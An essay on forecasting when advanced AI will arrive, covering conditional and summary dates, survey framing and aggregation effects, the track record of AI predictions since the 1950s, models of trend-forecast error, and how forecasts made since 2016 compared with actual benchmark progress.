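Other conditions are easier to miss because they sit in a subordinate clause. In a remark that jessicata collected, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, called full automation of remote work within ten years the natural prediction if AI revenue kept growing at its current rate. But he gave that outcome only about a 30% chance. Quoting the extrapolation alone would attribute to him a forecast that he thinks is probably wrong.

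To get from a conditional forecast to an overall one, a forecaster also needs the chance that the condition holds and the chance of the event if it doesn't. Suppose someone gives an event a 40% chance by 2035 without a deliberate slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance. The overall probability is

0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.325.

Two people could agree on the technology and still give quite different overall figures because they disagree about governments.

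Conditional forecasts are often more useful to people who have to act. Sarma and colleagues note that officials can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything they do would change it. They recommend asking how the timeline would differ under particular investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. But only one of those futures will happen, so most of the forecasts will never be scored. Forecasters can also use a loose condition to excuse a wrong forecast. If the condition is "no major disruption", almost any bad year could count as a disruption, so the condition needs a resolution rule as much as the event does.

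### Most likely, median and mean dates

When forecasters give a single year, they may mean the most likely year (the mode), the median or the mean. In the example with a constant 5% chance each year, these are far apart. The most likely year is 2027, even though its chance is only 5%, because the event can happen in 2028 only if it doesn't happen in 2027. The median is the middle of 2040, and the mean wait is 20 years.

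The mean is the least useful of the three. If the event might never happen, the mean date is not finite, and even when it is finite, a few extreme answers can largely determine it. When researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey estimated how long it would take for HLMI to become 90% likely, the median answer was 50 years, while the mean, according to Adamczewski's analysis, was about 457,000 years.

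*AI 2027* shows how much confusion a most likely year can cause. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median date of 2027 when he began work on the scenario and 2028 when it came out in April 2025. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on Astral Codex Ten by another member of the team, they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year and because changing the text would have been annoying. The other authors had later medians, and Lifland's was 2031. The post suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning that events had about a 20% chance of moving at least that quickly.

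Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, had compared the old most likely year with newer figures of a different kind. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030. This was about two and a half years later than his earlier median, but his forecast seemed to have slipped by about three and a half years when measured from the middle of 2027.

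The newspapers were wrong, but the mistake was easy to make because *AI 2027* has the year in its title and gives the median in a less prominent place. As late as August 2026, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the team had tried to write down what was most likely on timelines, and that it was debatable whether this meant the median or the mode.

Another reason scenarios tend to run early is that a writer who chooses the most likely next step at every stage leaves out all the delays, since no single delay is likely. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of taking three months and a 20% chance of taking a year. The most likely result for every step is three months, so the scenario ends after 30 months. But the chance that all ten steps go smoothly is only 11% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), and the median project has two delays and takes 48 months. A scenario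 can therefore follow the most likely path at every step and still end well before the date the writer expects.

### Rewriting an executive's prediction

In 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term." jessicata filed the remark under 2029. The remark has a deadline, because the term ends on 20 January 2029, but it doesn't define AGI. "Probably" could mean anything from 51% to 95%, and "developed" could refer to a system that nobody outside the company has seen.

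Someone who held roughly this view on 1 December 2026 could put it like this:

> The event is the publication of a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which more than half of the institute's expert panel agree that AGI, as the institute defined it in spring 2026, exists. As of 1 December 2026, I give this a 20% chance by 31 December 2027, 60% by 20 January 2029, 80% by 31 December 2035 and 90% by 31 December 2060. I give a 5% chance that it never happens. These figures allow for wars, recessions and government bans. My median date is October 2028.

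The numbers are illustrations, not Altman's, and he might reject them. He might also reasonably object that the new version is harder to satisfy, because it requires a product on sale and a panel's agreement, and both could come a year or more after the system first ran. He could then move the probabilities later or propose another test. Nobody could have identified these objections from the original wording.

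A few public forecasts already come close to this standard. The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and separate probabilities for other years. He defined AGI as AI that can replace people at lower cost in the "power-weighted majority" of human jobs. He did not specify how to weight jobs by power, and two honest judges could easily disagree about that.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

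People often don't have a complete probability curve in mind before they're asked for one, and how they're asked affects the curve they give. AI Impacts' 2023 survey split its respondents at random. Half gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and their median answer for 50% was 20 years. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their median answer was 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years.

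The difference remained after Grace and colleagues turned the answers into average curves. The 50% date was 17 years away for respondents who named years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 weights both groups equally, so it falls between about 2040 and about 2057. The researchers had seen the same effect in 2016 and 2022, and they don't know which form of the question gives more accurate answers.

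The cause is unclear. People may hesitate to give probabilities near 0% or 100%, which would pull their answers towards the middle of the scale. That could explain low probabilities for distant years, but it would also produce high ones for near years, and the median for ten years ahead was just 10%. Respondents who named years gave HLMI a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within 20, which implies roughly 23% within ten. Alternatively, people who have to name a year may start from the present and not move far enough from it.

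Forecasters can at least check for this effect by naming a median year, then giving probabilities for some other dates and seeing whether the two sets of answers fit on one curve. If they don't, the gap roughly indicates how firm the forecast is.

A question can also produce a number that looks like a probability but isn't one. The 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030, quoted earlier from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, is an example. The institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for events, but it first reported their answers as probabilities. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that someone who thinks 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer "30%" whether they are 99% sure or only 51% sure. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has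 a 55% chance of winning. The institute later corrected its wording.

Researchers make further choices when they combine the answers. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each person's three points. This curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often misses one of the points. Adamczewski found one bad case in which a respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed, possibly because most of the original fits were acceptable.

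The method of averaging matters more. Suppose five people put the chance of an event by 2060 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%. The mean is 20% because one person answered 80%, while the median is 5%. AI Impacts used means, while Adamczewski used medians and also pooled the answers about tasks (HLMI) with those about occupations (full automation of labour), giving each question equal weight.

| Answers and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
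|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His table gives 2110 for occupations, but the published figure is 2116. Pooling accounts for most of the move to 2073, because his method gives about the same 50% dates as AI Impacts' when he applies it to each question separately. Switching to medians mainly moves the dates for low probabilities later and those for high probabilities earlier, which is why the pooled answers reach 80% sooner than either set does under the original method.

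Neither the mean nor the median describes the group well when opinion splits into camps. Adamczewski found one large cluster of answers near 0% and another near 100% on whether every occupation will be automatable by 2080 or by 2100. He chose the median for convenience and has very little confidence that it is better than the mean. He argues for pooling the answers because readers will remember a single date whatever researchers do. He found seven articles that cited either of the survey's dates, and six of them gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks.

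Pooling stops people from choosing the date they prefer, but it also hides the unexplained gap between the two dates. Adamczewski's other advice is sound with or without pooling. He would replace the median year with two points on the curve, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103, and show how much the respondents disagreed. For 2048, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 1% to 60%.

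### Broad and narrow forecasts

Informed people from several fields disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive, so Ord thinks almost everyone should hold a broad forecast. A forecaster with a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are badly wrong. Ord also points out that people known for predicting early dates often hold broad forecasts. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028 and his median is 2030, but his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away.

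On a forecast like Ord's, AI could well transform the world within a few years, but it is more likely to take 10 to 20. People who worry about catastrophe or hope for enormous benefits tend to stress the early possibility because so much would depend on it, while more cautious people stress the later one because it is more probable. Ord suspects that a substantial part of the argument over timelines comes from this difference in emphasis, much like the quarrel over "overhyped" AI.

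Stating a forecast as a single year also leads to bad plans. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next one, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared. Considering the full range of dates can also justify slow projects. Ord estimates that a new book takes about five years to have much influence and that there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving first, so most of the book's expected value remains.

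One advantage of narrow forecasts is that people can learn from them sooner. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Suppose this means 95% by the end of 2030, and that another forecaster gives the same event 20%. Their Brier scores will be 0.0025 and 0.64 if it happens, and 0.90 and 0.04 if it doesn't, so by the end of 2030 one of them will have been badly wrong. It may not be possible to test a forecast spread over a century this way in its author's lifetime.

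Disagreement among experts is also an imperfect guide to how broad a forecast should be. Some of it comes from differences in definitions and question formats, not from different views about the technology. If forecasters all adjust towards each other's views before answering, a survey counts the same opinions several times. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing their own estimate alongside one adjusted for other people's views.

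A narrow range is easiest to defend when the forecaster has evidence that others lack. Amodei sees unreleased models, although he also has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will soon be very powerful. But Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Inside knowledge evidently isn't enough to determine the date, so Ord's broad range is the better default for transformative impact. A narrower range is reasonable for nearer events that depend on a well-measured trend or a construction schedule.

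## How older AI and technology forecasts fared, by distance ahead

Past errors are the best guide to how broad a forecaster's range should be. Predictions about AI are the most directly relevant and go back to the 1950s, but there are few of them, and they come mostly from people with strong views. Forecasts of other technologies and of world politics are less relevant, but researchers have measured how their errors grow over 5, 10 and 25 years.

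### What the founders of AI predicted

AI became a field of research in 1956, and its founders made their boldest predictions over the next 15 years. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original texts of many of them. The main ones with a date, or something close to one, are these:

| Made | Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
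| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | Unclear, for lack of an agreed test |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| 1961 | Marvin Minsky | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | Had not happened when Minsky died in 2016 |
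| 1962 | I. J. Good | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Missed |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation, so by the 1990s | Missed |
| 1970 | I. J. Good | An "ultraintelligent machine" | 1984–2004 | Missed |

Simon's chess prediction, from a talk that he and Allen Newell published in 1958, is the easiest to judge. He expected the milestone in 10 years, but it took 40. The prediction mattered because many early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought. Deep Blue showed otherwise, since it could do nothing except play chess. Someone could have predicted the year of its 1997 match correctly and still have been wrong by decades about when machines would have the broader abilities that chess was supposed to indicate.

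People often quote Simon's 1960 prediction as the classic case of overconfidence, and often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. This is only a partial defence, because comparative advantage determines which jobs people keep when machines could do all of them, and Simon did not qualify his claim about what machines could do. That claim proved wrong, whether dated from 1960 or 1965. But he did separate capability from employment, and he correctly expected people to still have plenty of work in 1980.

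Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, was unusual in giving a range. In 1959 he put the wait at 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means 13 to 30 years. This estimate was conditional on somebody building the machine within 100 years, which Good thought "odds on". The actual wait has been more than 60 years, even if today's language models qualify. His later forecasts moved the date back by about 16 years, from 1978 to about 1994, in only eight years.

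The most extreme prediction from the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong and described a research robot hurrying from office to office when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later claimed to have shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this range is from 1981, so it doesn't establish what he believed in 1970.

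### The sceptics

Some critics made the opposite mistake. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that machines could not translate between languages, because translation takes intuition. Millions of people now use machine translation every day. Taube also seems to have argued that machines could not learn, though he admitted that some programs had already learned to play draughts.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a much better critique, a 1965 report for RAND called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that programs made of explicit rules could not reproduce the informal judgment people use in ambiguous situations, so early successes on well-defined problems would not extend to harder ones. Muehlhauser suspected the report was poor before he studied it, but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

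Dreyfus went wrong mainly by claiming too much. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when other passages show that he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Taken literally, many of those sentences are false, because language models run on digital computers. He also wrote in his report that no program could play even amateur chess, but in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him.

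Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, avoided both kinds of error by forecasting each method separately and saying how far ahead he was looking. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances within 10 or 20 years from programs that search for solutions using rules of thumb. He thought that simulating networks of nerve cells had a long-range future, but he did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two. Neural networks had produced nothing spectacular by 1983, and they later became the basis of modern AI.

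### How widespread the optimism was

Muehlhauser found that some leading AI researchers thought success was 20 years away between 1956 and about 1973, while most researchers published nothing on the subject. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier predictions had embarrassed the field.

The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about something more modest than human-level AI: companies were buying "expert systems", programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow job. By 1986, one of these programs was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year. Researchers who later searched for predictions of human-level AI found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and none had much to do with the boom. Senior researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to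 warn their colleagues against promising too much.

A survey from 1972 also suggests that the founders were not typical. Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022, so well over half of the respondents gave dates that were too early, unless one counts ChatGPT, released that November, as having adult human intelligence.

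But the typical error may turn out to be modest. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that the median answer in the 1972 survey was about 50 years, although the survey offered no options between 20 and 50. If the predicted event happens in 2042, the date that the latest survey of researchers gives for HLMI, the wait will have been 70 years. The 1972 median will then have been too short by a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of four for Simon's chess prediction.

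### A database of predictions, and a mistake in reading it

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of the whole record. It draws on a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for machines with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range.

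Of 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar distribution of time frames. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and that recent predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones. They also found little support for the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

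The finding about experts came from misreading a spreadsheet. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data recorded how each person had arrived at a date, not whether that person was an expert. One of the options was "expert authority", which seems to have meant relying on expert opinion without giving further reasons. Sixty-two predictions had this label, exactly the number of supposed experts. Five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

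Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by what the forecasters did:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their predictions differ. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same collection with 65 predictions, has a similar pattern. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The natural explanation is that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, which is a reason to discount their dates, though they could still be right.

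The predictions still cluster somewhat around 20 years, but this is weak evidence of a general human habit because many of the forecasters knew each other. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: five from the first AI scientists, 18 from futurists who had largely gathered on the same mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews one man conducted in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who assembled the original collection worked for an institute with close ties to those futurists. A search that started among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different predictions.

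### Why failed predictions look shorter

AI Impacts identified a separate problem with the comparison with failed predictions. Predictions for the near future fail first, so a collection of failures contains too many of them. Suppose that every year from 1980 to 2010, a third of forecasters said AI was 10 years away, a third said 20 and a third said 30. By the end of 2010, all the 10-year predictions made up to 2000 would have failed, along with the 20-year predictions made up to 1990 and the 30-year predictions made in 1980. Nearly two-thirds of the failures would be 10-year predictions and only 3% would be 30-year ones, even though forecasters made all three equally often throughout.

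Failed predictions should therefore have shorter waits than the rest. If the waits are the same, recent forecasters must have been giving shorter waits than earlier ones did, which is not what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. Comparing old and new predictions directly is a better test. When AI Impacts did this, predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waits, but all six from before 1980 gave less than 30 years, the median for the collection. The chance of that would be less than 2% if the early forecasters had been no more optimistic than the later ones.

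People who predict the same wait decade after decade may be ignoring the evidence, or they may be reasoning correctly. The forecaster described earlier, who gives an event a constant 5% chance each year, would predict a median wait of 13.5 years whenever asked.

Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction of when it will arrive has either failed or is still open. This would be true whether it was one year away or a hundred, so past failures cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for forecasts made in 2026. They do show that a few prominent people were far too confident between 1957 and 1970.

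The record of older forecasts may help correct particular kinds of forecast. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that voluntary public statements give dates less than a decade too early, because exciting predictions get more attention, and that groups selected for optimism give dates around two decades too early. Both figures are rough guesses, but the first has some support, since surveys tended to give later dates than public statements by similar people. It is therefore reasonable to assume that an executive's public remark is a few years more optimistic than the same person's answer to an anonymous survey would be. Adding two decades to every researcher's date would be rash, because forecasters since 2016 have often underestimated AI.

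### How errors grow when a forecaster extends a trend

Technology forecasters often have a measured trend to work from, which the founders of AI lacked. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well such trends predict the future. They collected cost data on 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, they forecast later costs using only the six years of data up to that year, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

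In their simplest model, cost follows a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. The effect of each shock is permanent, so if a shortage raises the price of solar panels by 10% one year, the model's forecast for every later year is 10% higher than it would otherwise have been.

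To forecast τ years ahead, one averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ, then extends the line. This can go wrong for two reasons:

- **Future shocks.** There will be τ of them, each with variance K², so together they contribute τK².
- **A wrong estimate of the trend.** An average of m noisy changes has variance K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake for every year ahead, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ², so the contribution is τ²K²/m.

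The expected squared error is therefore

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The formula in the paper has an extra factor, (m − 1)/(m − 3), because K also has to be estimated from the data. That factor is the same at every distance, so it cancels when one compares a ten-year forecast with a one-year forecast. The variable m is the number of yearly changes, not the number of years of data, so m = 6 requires seven years.

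With m = 6, the expression in brackets is 1.17 at one year, 9.17 at five and 26.67 at ten. The typical error is the square root, so compared with one year ahead it is

√(9.17 / 1.17) ≈ 2.8 times as large at five years, and

√(26.67 / 1.17) ≈ 4.8 times as large at ten.

If future shocks were the only source of error, the ten-year error would be 3.2 times the one-year error. The rest of the increase comes from not knowing the trend, which becomes the larger source of error once τ is greater than m. For a forecaster who has six yearly changes and looks ten years ahead, uncertainty about the trend therefore adds more to the expected error than future shocks do.

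Farmer and Lafond found that errors grew with distance much as the model predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. This seems to be because good and bad years come in runs. A second version of the model, which allows for these runs, fitted the data well. With m = 6, it predicts that the typical error will be about 3.6 times the one-year error at five years and 6.3 times at ten. There was also some evidence that progress beyond about 11 years was slower than the trend implied, but few data series were long enough to test this.

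A forecaster of dates needs to know what these errors mean in years. In the data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. For one whose cost falls by about 40% a year, the fitted relationship puts a typical shock at about 0.8 of a year's progress. The two versions of the model then give these typical errors, again with m = 6:

| Distance | Independent shocks | Shocks that come in runs |
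|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.4 years' progress | 3.1 years' progress |
| 10 years | 4.1 years' progress | 5.4 years' progress |

These are standard deviations, so roughly a third of forecasts would miss by more. If a trend is forecast to reach some level in ten years, it could easily get there four or five years early or late.

A longer record of past data makes forecasts more certain, but the range of likely outcomes can still be wide. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, after their price had fallen by about 10% a year for 33 years. The model's central forecast for 2030 works out at about 15 cents per watt, but the 95% range runs from 2 cents to about $1.20. Under the model, there was a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

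Even these ranges are probably too narrow for a new technology. Farmer and Lafond used the complete record to decide which technologies were improving, so they dropped nuclear power, whose costs rose, although nobody in the 1950s could have known to leave it out. For several decades, expert forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Forecasters today have the same difficulty telling whether a promising technology's costs will fall, as those of solar panels did, or rise, as those of nuclear power did.

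### Predicting events 10 and 25 years ahead

Many forecasts are about events or targets, with no model of how the errors should grow. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) examined the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that surprisingly little can be learned from the old exercises. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and often nobody had planned to check the results. Many of the predictions were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether any machine of that time, such as a chess computer, fit the description.

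Researchers have nevertheless tried to grade large collections of forecasts. The attempt with the clearest methods was a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues. Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up from the same team on long-range forecasts alone, and Mullins published it in 2018. Muehlhauser still found the results hard to interpret, partly because he was not convinced by the team's estimates of how well random guesses would have done. Without a good benchmark, a high success rate could just mean that the predictions were easy.

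A few of the clearly worded forecasts in the follow-up show the difficulty. The outcomes here are approximate:

| Made | Forecast for 2000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | World population of 6.35 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 1972 | Carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million | 370 parts per million |
| 1977 | American cars average 27–29 miles per gallon | 28 for new cars, 22 for all cars on the road |
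| 1967 | Installed power in the European Economic Community of 370,000 megawatts, up from 3,700 in 1970 | 120,000 megawatts of nuclear power in the larger European Union |

The carbon dioxide forecast was within 3% of the actual level, but the level was already about 327 parts per million in 1972, and the forecast overestimated the rise from there by about a quarter. The fuel forecast was right for new cars but wrong for cars as a whole, although Muehlhauser counts it among the precise ones. The power forecast must have meant nuclear power, since total capacity was already far above 3,700 megawatts in 1970. It was too high by a factor of about three. These examples are not a fair sample, but it makes sense that the worst miss was the forecast that a young technology would grow a hundredfold.

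The forecasting tournaments that identified superforecasters are better designed, but most of their questions closed within six months.

The best evidence on longer-range forecasts comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 Philip Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people similar questions, along with questions about 40 possible border changes and secessions. All the answers could be scored by 2022.

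Over 25 years, change occurred in 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases. Nuclear specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else (lower is better). They were particularly good at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain.

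Accuracy declined with distance in both cases, but much faster for borders. The regression lines that Tetlock and colleagues fitted imply these scores for non-specialists:

| Distance | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.04 | 0.055 |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 25 years | 0.08 | 0.155 |

At 25 years, always predicting no change would have scored 0.12 on nuclear status and 0.225 on borders. The forecasters did better than that, so they still had some skill that far ahead. Their performance declined with distance partly because the questions became harder. Almost nothing changed over five years, so predicting no change scored well, but more countries changed over 25 years.

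The results are encouraging, but Tetlock and colleagues chose topics that would give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Nuclear programmes and territorial disputes develop slowly, and informed people can list most of the likely candidates in advance. The study was also very small, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Chance events could have changed the result. The specialists would have had a larger lead if Iran had built a bomb by 2022, and a nuclear war would have eliminated that lead.

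### Applying the record to AI

The nuclear specialists had an advantage because building a bomb takes reactors, enrichment plants and years of work. Chip factories, power stations and data centres also take years to build, so people who follow them closely should be able to forecast computing power in 2031 better than a generalist can. It is much less clear that they know more about when AI will transform the economy, because there are no similar countries to compare and the industrial revolution is a single case.

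The formula for errors in a trend applies most directly to measured series such as benchmark scores. METR's task lengths go back to models released in 2019, which gives about seven years of data, as in the example with m = 6. The formula assumes that the future will resemble the measured past, and it can't be used to work out what level on the trend would be transformative. Early AI researchers had a clear milestone in chess and a plausible reason to think that general intelligence would come with it, but it did not. People now have similar reasons for treating some benchmarks as a sign of AGI, and they could be wrong in the same way.

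How much weight to give the trend depends on what transformative AI still requires. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video games, for example, usually come out late, but seldom absurdly late. Insight is harder to predict. Nobody can say with much confidence when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since 1859. If larger models and steady engineering are enough for transformative AI, Farmer and Lafond's errors are a reasonable starting point for estimating how far off a forecast might be. If it needs a new idea, forecasters are in much the same position as Simon and Minsky were.

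Experts disagree about whether the present approach is enough to reach AGI. In the survey of 103 researchers described earlier, about half thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. A forecaster can estimate the chance in each case and weight the two, as with a possible slowdown. Another decade of trend data would sharpen the estimate if the present approach is enough, but would not help much if AGI needs a new idea.

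The early errors also help to check, roughly, whether a range is wide enough. Simon's wait for a chess champion was four times as long as he expected. Good's wait for an artificial brain was at least three times as long as he expected, and he had allowed for a factor of only one and a half. Someone who expects transformative impact in ten years and allows for a factor of four in either direction would have a range of two and a half to 40 years. The founders' errors justify only the upper end of that range, because all of them expected success too early. More recent forecasts would have to justify the lower end.

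## How forecasts made since 2016 have fared

Forecasts made since 2016 have been wrong in both directions, depending mostly on their subject. People have usually expected AI's test scores and AI companies' revenue to rise more slowly than they did. They have also expected machines to replace workers sooner than they have. Most correctly expected little change in national output by now.

### Milestones from the 2016 survey

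AI Impacts' 2016 survey also asked researchers when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Levermore (2023) scored the answers six and a half years later. The researchers' probabilities implied that about nine of the milestones would be feasible by then, and he judged that ten were. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.27 if they had predicted waits 50% longer and 0.29 if they had predicted waits a third shorter, so their forecasts were not strongly biased towards optimism or pessimism overall.

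Even so, 0.21 is a modest score. Someone who gave each of the 32 milestones a 31% chance, matching the 10 that AI reached, would have done as well. Nobody knew that proportion in advance, and Levermore rounded the forecasts down, which probably made them look slightly worse than they were. But the researchers were clearly better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. The median forecast for writing good Python code was ten years, and AI could do it in less than seven. The forecast was five and a half years for folding laundry and four years for winning at the video game *Angry Birds*, but Levermore found no public system that had done either.

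Some of his grades are disputable. For example, three months after ChatGPT came out, he ruled that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would get high marks. He estimated that AI had reached between 7 and 15 of the milestones. If it had reached 15, the researchers had expected progress to be slower than it was.

### Test scores

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems, on which the best model then scored 6.9%.

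| Date | Forecast MATH score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 94.8% (by January 2025) |

The last score settled the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). The forecasters also expected a top score of 57.1% in June 2022 on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, but the best model scored 67.5%. Both 2022 results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges.

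The 50.3% for 2022 came from a model called Minerva, whose makers published the result on 30 June, the day the forecast fell due. If they had published it a day later, the best MATH score on the due date would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly optimistic.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the error. Steinhardt separately paid an experienced forecasting group about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and Minerva's score was already near the 75th percentile of the group's forecast.

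Forecasters who adjusted after Minerva did much better. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the June 2023 result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus forecasters did about as well. On Hypermind, another platform, paid forecasters' predictions for MMLU were again far too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds. The institute has since scored 38 of the 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute) reports that the experts had given the AI results that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters had given them 9.7%. The biggest surprise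 was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. AI may have differed because a better model can raise a benchmark score immediately, while making hydrogen cheaply requires factories.

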